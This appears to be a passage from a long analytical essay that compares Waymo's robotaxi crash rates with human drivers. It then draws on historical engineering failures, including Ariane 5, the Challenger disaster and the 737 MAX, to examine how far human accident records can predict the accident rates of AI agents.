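Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the AI systems whose accidents researchers have compared most thoroughly with people's. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, reports on its public safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A robotaxi has a narrower job than an agent that runs code and sends emails, but it also acts for hours with nobody at the controls, and it can kill someone by accident.

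Researchers who study robotaxis count the cars' crashes and compare them with the human rate to judge whether the count is high or low. Someone who argues from pilots to agents instead uses human accidents to predict machine accidents that nobody has counted yet. If human drivers turned out to crash twice as often as everyone thought, a forecast of agents' accidents based on human rates would double, but the number of crashes Waymo's cars have had would stay the same. A good result for Waymo is therefore no evidence that human records can predict what machines will do.

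### Matching the two records

Companies report minor crashes that ordinary drivers often don't. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and until June 2025 its order covered almost any physical contact. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of American crashes, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police.

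*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for dealing with such differences. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, a study of crashes that have already happened. Seven of the 15 authors worked for companies developing driverless vehicles: four at Waymo, two at Cruise, which General Motors owned, and one at Torc Robotics. The others came from universities, insurers and research institutes, including two from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Waymo therefore helped write the rules that researchers use to judge its own cars. Most of the rules are ordinary good practice in epidemiology, though, and some work against the companies. For example, *RAVE Checklist* advises researchers who can't remove a bias to prefer assumptions that make the driverless car look less safe.

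Researchers can bring the reporting thresholds into line in several ways. They can count only crashes that both sides record fairly reliably, such as those in which an airbag deployed. They can read each company report and judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Or they can scale up the human count. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the number reported is 68% of the total, so the correction is

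true crashes = reported crashes ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47 × reported crashes

This works only if the 32% is right for the city. If the local figure were 20%, the multiplier would be 1.25, and using 1.47 would overstate human crashes by about 18%.

For most of the work that AI agents do, nobody keeps a comparable record of human mistakes. A driver who injures someone has to tell the police, but a system administrator who deletes the wrong folder and quickly restores it may tell nobody. If a developer logged every mistake its agent made and compared the total with only the mistakes that administrators had reported, the agent would look much worse than it was.

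The roads in the two records have to be similar too. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways in the years most of these studies cover, so researchers remove freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human record. Crash rates also differ between streets within a city. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a San Francisco fleet that began in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After the company launched a commercial service, the fleet moved towards denser districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30% above that average. Anthropic's imaginary mountaineering guide similarly got harder climbs as she got better. If a fleet's crash rate stayed level during such an expansion, its driving probably improved.

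A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so researchers have to count human-driven vehicles the same way. Nationally, the human rate per vehicle is 1.8 times the rate per crash, so comparing a company's crashed vehicles with human crashes makes the company look nearly twice as dangerous as it should.

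### What the crash counts show

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human crash rates. The driverless cars had a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes and an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), where ADS means automated driving system. Kusano's team later extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

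The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another measure, the liability claims that other people make after a crash. These don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's cars are new and well equipped, which might explain some of the gap. But compared only with people driving recent models, Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury.

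Claims data also have weaknesses. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) criticised an earlier claims study covering 3.8 million miles because it relied on estimates of how far insured people drive. The study also combined San Francisco with Phoenix, so readers couldn't tell how the results differed between two very different cities.

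The IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger is the most independent of these, although it depends on Waymo for the mileage. They began with 1,692 reports that companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 241 of these, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event did not count as a crash. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that 159 were of crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

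Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles ≈ 1.28 per million miles

human drivers: 900,509 crashed vehicles ÷ 222 billion miles ≈ 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the result. At the human crash rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. The gap would close only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they considered too minor to report.

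The mix of cities doesn't explain Waymo's lower crash rate either. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is relatively high, and about a third in San Francisco, where it is relatively low. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula, gives a human rate of about 3.8 crashes per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that. The difference varies a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

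Waymo's own page has the most miles. It gives these results up to June 2026, with the number of crashes calculated from its percentages:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

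These studies don't independently confirm one another, because the later totals include Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Their methods overlap less than their mileage does. Police reports, insurance claims and the IIHS researchers' reading of each incident have different faults, but all three give Waymo a rate well below the human one.

The benchmark is also lower than the one in the pilot argument, because it is the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that this measures how people do drive rather than how well they could. Beating the average driver by 68% doesn't show that a machine would beat a careful professional.

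### Two human rates for the same city

The IIHS researchers and Waymo both calculated rates of injury crashes, and their human rates are far apart.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 | −81% |
| All cities, Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.31 | −76% |
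| San Francisco, Waymo | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which multiplies the rate by 1.47. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS researchers used the Census Bureau's whole urban area. The two calculations also cover different years.

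For all cities together, the percentages agree even though the rates differ. Waymo counts injuries more broadly than IIHS for both human drivers and its own cars, so both of its rates are about two and a half times higher, and most of the excess cancels when one is divided by the other. As with pilots, a ratio can still be useful when mismatches in the data make the rates themselves useless. Anyone who used a human rate from one of these calculations to predict the number of robotaxi injuries could be wrong by a factor of two or more because of the human rate alone.

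In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate is 47% lower than that of human drivers even in the harshest comparison, which sets Waymo's broader count of its own crashes against the lower human rate from IIHS. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries, while the human rate leaves many of them out.

### Which crashes became rarer

Only a few companies publish their mileage, so Jang compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage. He used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories NHTSA uses for human crashes. The full set has 2,450 incidents, but the comparison covers only 828 because national data on human crashes stop at 2024.

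Two crash types made up a clearly smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers under every definition he tried. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers, and for single-vehicle crashes it was 19% to 56%. In rear-end collisions, the driverless car was seldom the one behind. It hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it.

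Like GAO's percentages for pilots in fatal accidents, these figures are shares, so they can't show whether a type of crash became rarer per mile. The mileage studies can, at least for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile and a 91% lower rate of running into the vehicle ahead.

Jang also found problems in the data that could mislead anyone comparing agents with people. Companies often tow a driverless car after a minor crash because it can't continue with a damaged sensor, so a tow indicates a less serious crash for a robotaxi than for a family car. About half of the driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside who could be injured, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries.

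The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and their wording affected the language model too, which tended to follow their account of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these, although its instructions were to go by the point of contact. Jang therefore based his rear-end result on the recorded damage. Developers who use one AI system to classify another's accidents from reports they wrote themselves will probably have the same problem.

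### Comparisons that still have too few crashes

The IIHS researchers could conclude little about cyclists from 50 million miles of driving. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's page, which covers more than five times the mileage, lists nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected at the human rate. With the added mileage, it seems that Waymo's cars crash with cyclists less often than human drivers do, although the later count is the company's own and includes only crashes that caused injuries.

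Other questions remain open. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with about 13 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. The cars have driven few miles on freeways so far and almost none in snow.

Deaths matter most and are the hardest to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's record is compatible with a rate as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

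At the same human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful test. It groups fatal crashes with those that caused a serious injury, and there were about three in total. If none of the three was fatal, chance would be a poor explanation, since a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance only about once in 400 times. If all three were fatal, such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

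Scanlon and colleagues warn against using the 82% reduction in injuries to estimate the reduction in deaths. Minor and fatal crashes have partly different causes, as do the minor and serious accidents in Heinrich's triangle. A fleet could avoid nearly all the high-speed crashes that kill people and still be hit from behind at traffic lights.

### The companies missing from the average

Claims that driverless cars are safer than people usually refer to Waymo's cars. Chen and Shladover compared several fleets within San Francisco, using mileage that companies had to report to California regulators. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often per mile than Uber's human drivers, and driverless Cruise cars crashed more often. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to show whether either company's driverless cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Their Uber figures also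 came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic.

Cruise stopped driving without humans in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The federal records include its crashes, 41 of them from driverless operation that the IIHS researchers thought people might have reported, but the researchers had no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. The commonly quoted rate therefore comes from a company that stayed in business and chose to publish its mileage. The same kind of selection made the imaginary group of pilots look safer after the reckless ones had crashed.

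It is hard to measure how often driverless cars crash without relying on the companies' own data. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the operator of an AI system usually has the most complete record of its use and also an interest in the result. Waymo lets outsiders download its crash list and mileage, so they can at least recalculate its crash rate. Without mileage data from other companies, it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

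The comparison between Waymo and Cruise is more discouraging for forecasts about AI agents than the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The two fleets did the same job in the same city with the same kind of technology, so they were more alike than any pilot and any AI agent. If the difference Chen and Shladover saw was real, Waymo's record would still have been a bad guide to Cruise's.

### Forecasts made before the miles

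Before robotaxis had driven far, people used human crash data to predict how safe the cars would be. The best-known forecast was based on a survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007. NHTSA reported in 2015 that the survey's investigators had assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of cases. Many people shortened this to "94% of crashes are due to human error" and concluded that cars without human drivers would prevent nearly all crashes.

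The critical reason is only the last event in the chain that led to a crash, and NHTSA cautioned that it shouldn't be read as the cause. If someone brakes too late on an icy bend, investigators may name the driver, but gritting the road might have prevented the crash as well. The inference also leaves out the machine's own mistakes:

new crashes = old crashes − crashes prevented + crashes added

Human crash records contain information about the crashes that driverless cars might prevent, but not about new ones they might cause. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, and driverless cars would prevent 94 of them but cause 26 new ones. The total would be 32, a reduction of 68%. Driverless cars that prevented 68 crashes and caused no new ones would have the same total.

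In 2020, IIHS researchers used crashes from the same survey to make a much lower estimate. They reasoned that a driverless car with excellent sensors would avoid crashes that happened because the driver failed to notice a hazard or was unfit to drive, for example because they were drunk or asleep. These made up about a third of the crashes. The rest included crashes caused by speeding or by misjudging what others would do, which the cars would avoid only if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. In Evans's terms, better sensors improve a driver's performance, while the choice of speed is behaviour.

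The 68% reduction is about twice that estimate of a third, so a third was not the upper limit for this fleet on these streets. The result doesn't refute the reasoning behind the estimate, which assumed cars that drove much as people do, because Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits. A company that sold cars to private owners might let them choose a faster setting, and its reduction could be closer to a third.

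Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries is close to the 94% figure only by coincidence and doesn't confirm it. The 94% is the share of human crashes in which the driver made the last mistake, while the 95% comes from comparing two rates of serious injury. Because the 95% is based on about three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

Both forecasts were about driverless cars replacing human drivers, which nobody has observed because robotaxis are still a tiny part of the traffic. In 54 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the IIHS researchers did not think the Waymo car was the main contributor. Many of those crashes might not happen if the other vehicles were driverless too, but new kinds of crash could appear when thousands of cars with the same software meet one another.

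### Faults that affect the whole fleet

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and many asked at once. Human drivers at the same junctions made thousands of separate decisions, some of them bad, without all having to wait for the same few people.

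Waymo also recalled its software that month because its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children. It suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Such faults can barely affect a crash rate. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches its car, so it counts another driver running into a stalled robotaxi but not a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds to the total of crash-free miles, just as outcome-based training rewards a shortcut that happens to work. When a shared fault does cause crashes, an average over several years also doesn't show how closely they were correlated.

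A fault in new software would also show up slowly in the average, because Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After another 10 million miles, which the fleet covers in weeks, the overall rate would have risen only to about 0.69. Those 10 million miles alone would include about 13 injury crashes, compared with about seven expected at the old rate. If the rate had not changed, a count that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

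## Where analogies from earlier technologies misled

Engineers judged new systems by the records of old ones long before anyone compared robotaxis with human drivers. Investigators have documented several cases where this failed, often in enough detail to tell whether checking causes, exposure, incentives, feedback and independence could have revealed the problem in time.

### Ariane 5's guidance software

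The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996, carrying four research satellites. Less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, but nobody was hurt.

Ariane 5 tracked its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit containing sensors and a computer. Engineers had taken the unit's design and nearly all its software from Ariane 4, where both worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the explosion to the part of this software that aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would match.

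The software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's path the number stayed well below that limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large. The computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

Ariane 501's backup unit ran the same software as the active unit and had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The Inquiry Board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, which a backup can usually cover. Because of that habit, the software switched off two physically healthy units.

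Ariane 4 had never had this failure because none of its flights had exposed the software to such high values. That record made reusing the software look safe, but more successful flights would not have tested how it handled those values. A forecaster checking causes would have asked what kept the number below the limit on Ariane 4 and whether Ariane 5 had the same protection.

The engineers identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had little spare capacity and they believed those values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would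 have exposed the fault. The team had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered the units already proven.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

*N-version programming* replaces identical backups with separately written ones. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The idea comes from hardware, where spares help because parts wear out at different times. David Eckhardt and colleagues at NASA pointed out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that software fails because of design mistakes, so it doesn't automatically get the same benefit.

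*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on another million.

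Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the same misunderstanding. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is 0 degrees when that point is at an end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

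Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, rejected the study. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), he argued that it measured only a casual process carried out by "classroom programmers", whereas his own method had strict rules for keeping teams apart and recording every message they received. He also thought it was too early to draw numerical conclusions while researchers were still refining the method.

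Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of their programmers worked 3,000 miles apart, and that every set of correlated failures involved both universities. They also pointed out that the experiment their critics cited had counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures, which different faults can also cause. Their strongest point is that Eckhardt's group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

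Avizienis was right that the amount of overlap could depend on how the teams worked. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem. They didn't conclude that voting was useless, and their data suggest it helped a great deal. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated how often a vote among three of the programs would have failed, averaged over every possible set of three. The last row of this table follows from the failure rates of the individual programs.

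| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 698 |
| Vote of three programs, actual | 37 |
| Vote of three programs, if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting reduced failures about 19-fold, but assuming independent failures would have led to a prediction of more than 600-fold. In the NASA data, the reduction ranged from about twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. The hardware analogy was therefore correct that voting reduces failures, but it greatly overstated the reduction.

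Knight and Leveson could test for independence because their programs failed often enough for them to count the failures. The same test would be impractical for the most critical systems. American regulators interpret their standard for such systems in passenger aircraft as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

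Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply, and people have started generating many versions of one program. Models that tend to choose the same wrong answers may well write programs with the same faults.

### The Space Shuttle's estimated risk

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven people. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

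NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one per 68 missions. If the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%, compared with about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Two losses are enough to reject the managers' estimate, but too few to show that the engineers' was exactly right.

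The managers were confident partly because they treated earlier flights as evidence about the next one. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, on several missions that returned safely. Officials took this as evidence that the seals were resilient, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. Feynman compared their reasoning to a Russian roulette player's taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

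It was also about 15°F colder when *Challenger* took off than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber seals a gap more slowly.

The managers could have found their error in advance with simple arithmetic. Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 8 per flight, so it couldn't support an estimate of 1 in 100,000. A check on feedback would also have revealed a problem, because officials counted flights with eroded seals as successes when they were near misses. Incentives may also have mattered, since the managers who defended the low figure would not be flying on the shuttle.

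### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The engineers of the Boeing 737 MAX relied too heavily on the competence of human experts. Boeing gave the plane larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a familiar problem, the tail's horizontal surface moving when it shouldn't, and to follow the usual procedure, which includes turning off two switches.

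Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure on the 737 MAX as they would to a runaway stabilizer. The assumption looked reasonable because pilots had trained for that problem for decades. But in the two fatal flights, a faulty sensor both activated MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down, and set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing hadn't described the software in the pilots' manual. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. American regulators then grounded the model for 20 months.

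In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's reasoning. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail by mistake, but it hadn't simulated the sensor fault that could cause this, so the pilots never had to deal with the other alarms the fault would trigger. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their final report that Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

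The day before the crash, another crew flying the Indonesian aircraft met the same fault, turned off the switches and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore find the right response, but they couldn't be relied on to do so every time.

A forecaster who wrote out the causal chain would have seen that the weak step was the pilot noticing and identifying the problem. Testing that step required only a simulator, a simulated sensor fault and some ordinary airline pilots. There was also an earlier warning in a 2012 simulator session, when one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

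The case also complicates the pilot argument, because pilots' low accident rates depend partly on aircraft that fail in ways pilots can understand. Qualified crews crashed when the alarms became confusing.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Pilots adopted checklists after a Boeing prototype crashed in 1935 because its crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Surgeons later borrowed the idea. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. The team goes through the list aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the theatre.

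*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. It compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 after. The share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with major complications from 11% to 7%.

Ontario asked its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

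The Ontario study's 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. That is compatible with a worthwhile benefit from checklists, but it rules out a fall of nearly half, like the one in the first study, for those hospitals over those months.

Several differences might explain the gap. The eight hospitals had local teams to introduce the checklist, and researchers collected data on the wards and in the theatres, which may have made staff more careful. Hospitals in Ontario were responding to a policy, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without stopping to talk. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, partly because its figures included many minor operations, so there may have been fewer deaths to prevent. Neither study had a control group, so some of the improvement at the eight hospitals may have had other causes.

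The change of profession may matter less than it seems. Both studies were about surgery, and the estimated fall in deaths shrank from 47% in the first to about 8% in the second, even though many of the hospitals used the same checklist or a close variant. If the size of an effect can change that much between hospitals, a forecaster has little reason to expect AI agents to show the same fourfold drop seen between novice and expert pilots.

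Some findings about people may apply at least as well to agents. Developers can make software refuse to delete a database until a separate program has confirmed that a backup exists, but a hospital can't easily make a tired surgeon pay attention. If Ontario's checklists disappointed because staff completed them without paying attention, an enforced check could work better with agents than it did with people. Nobody could have worked this out from the two percentages alone, because it depends on why the checklist succeeded in one place and not in the other.

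### Comparisons that held

The shuttle also provides a successful comparison. Feynman describes a range safety officer who estimated the risk from solid-fuel boosters by looking at earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were early flights of new designs, so a fairer figure for a mature rocket was about 1 in 50. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

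NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a vehicle with a crew would necessarily be much more reliable. But a crew can make a vehicle more reliable only by leading engineers to choose better parts or inspect them more carefully, and the estimate already allowed for this.

Each shuttle mission used two of these boosters, so 270 flew in all, and one failed. At 1 in 100, we would expect 2.7 failures, and there would be about a 25% chance of seeing one or none. The estimate was therefore about right or somewhat pessimistic, and far better than one based on the managers' figure. (*Columbia* was lost for a different reason, when insulating foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing, so the estimate didn't cover that risk.)

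The comparison held because the old and new rockets could fail for many of the same physical reasons, and the record included the failures. The comparison also allowed for the main known differences and gave only a rough range.

Software engineers have had similar success predicting how often a program will fail in use from how often it fails in tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that later use has confirmed some of these predictions in industry. The predictions worked when the test cases resembled the program's real work in kind and frequency. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers can't use a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another. Ariane 5's engineers did something close to this.

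An AI agent's accident rate on a random sample of its users' tasks should predict its rate next week fairly well, as long as the users and their tasks stay much the same.

### The condition that never varied

In each of the misleading cases, the old record depended on a condition that had hardly varied while people were collecting it.

| Old record | Condition it depended on | What changed |
|---|---|---|
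| Ariane 4's guidance software | Horizontal speed built up slowly | It built up five times as fast |
| Spare hardware parts | Parts wore out at different times | Programmers found the same things difficult |
| Shuttle flights before *Challenger* | Launches in milder weather | A much colder morning |
| Pilots' responses to a moving tail | One problem with clear signs | Several alarms at once |
| Checklists at eight hospitals | Local teams and researchers present | A policy covering a whole province |

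These conditions were easy to overlook because they were always present. The forecast that driverless cars would prevent 94% of crashes came from crash records with the same weakness, because every car in them had a human driver.

(The match isn't perfect for hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration disabled all three parts of a triple system, so the record did contain some warnings.)

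Some conditions also hardly vary in human accident records. Every pilot in them has a body, needs sleep, flies one aircraft at a time and spent years among other people before touching the controls. An AI agent has none of these features, and pilot statistics can't show which of them keep accident rates low, because no pilot lacks them.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These five bad comparisons, like McCammon's avalanche accidents, come from a record of failures. Investigators write long reports about rockets that explode, not about reused components that work. The cases can therefore show how an analogy goes wrong but not how often, so they aren't evidence that most comparisons are bad.

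The Ariane 501 investigation shows some of what accident records leave out. The Inquiry Board noted that reviewers in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures. Engineers left three variables unprotected, but the Board identified faulty reasoning about only one of them.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose a company reuses 1,000 components in a new product, and reviewers find that 200 will face a new condition. Five of the 200 later fail. Someone who studies only those five will conclude that the reviewers had a perfect warning sign and ignored it. But 195 of the 200 warnings would have been false alarms, and investigating them all might have cost more than the company could afford.

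The same caution applies to the claim that checking causes, exposure and independence would have caught these failures. The claim is most convincing when someone had already proposed the decisive test, as with Ariane 5, or had already seen a bad result, as with the 737 MAX. It is weaker for the checklist, because few people in 2009 could have known which features of the eight hospitals mattered.

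To find out how often such comparisons hold, researchers would have to list them before the results were known. For example, a developer could record each time its staff assume that a safety result for one agent will apply to the next version, and the size of the effect they expect. After a year, it could count how many of those assumptions were right, including those nobody had any reason to investigate.

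## Turning the test results into a forecast

Until someone has kept such a list and counted how many assumptions held, a forecaster has to judge from the tests how far to trust a comparison between people and agents. She should ignore the human figures completely after some failed tests and only give them less weight after others.

### What survives a failed test

People use human accident records to supply four things: the accident rate, how that rate changes as skill rises, a mechanism, and a counterexample. Each failed test rules out some of these uses but not others.

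| What the forecaster finds | What she can still use |
|---|---|
| Agents do a different mix of easy and hard tasks, in known proportions | Everything, after reweighting, if the rates match within each kind of task |
| Nobody knows how many hours the humans worked | Mechanism and counterexample |
| Accidents fell with experience only because reckless people left | Counterexample, and the slope if developers remove reckless versions just as reliably |
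| Agents lack a link in the causal chain | Only the counterexample |
| More capable agents choose riskier methods and lose little by causing harm | Mechanism, for tasks with a fixed procedure; counterexample |
| Training rewards risky steps that end well | Slope and mechanism, for frequent and obvious mistakes; counterexample |
| Minor and severe accidents have different causes | Everything, but only for the kind of accident in the record |
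| One trigger can make many agents fail together | Everything, but only for the average and not for the worst day |

If an argument fails several tests, it can be used only in ways that every relevant row allows. It can still serve as a counterexample, the least demanding use, no matter which tests it fails, but a counterexample does not help estimate how often skilled performers are reckless.

### Gates and discounts

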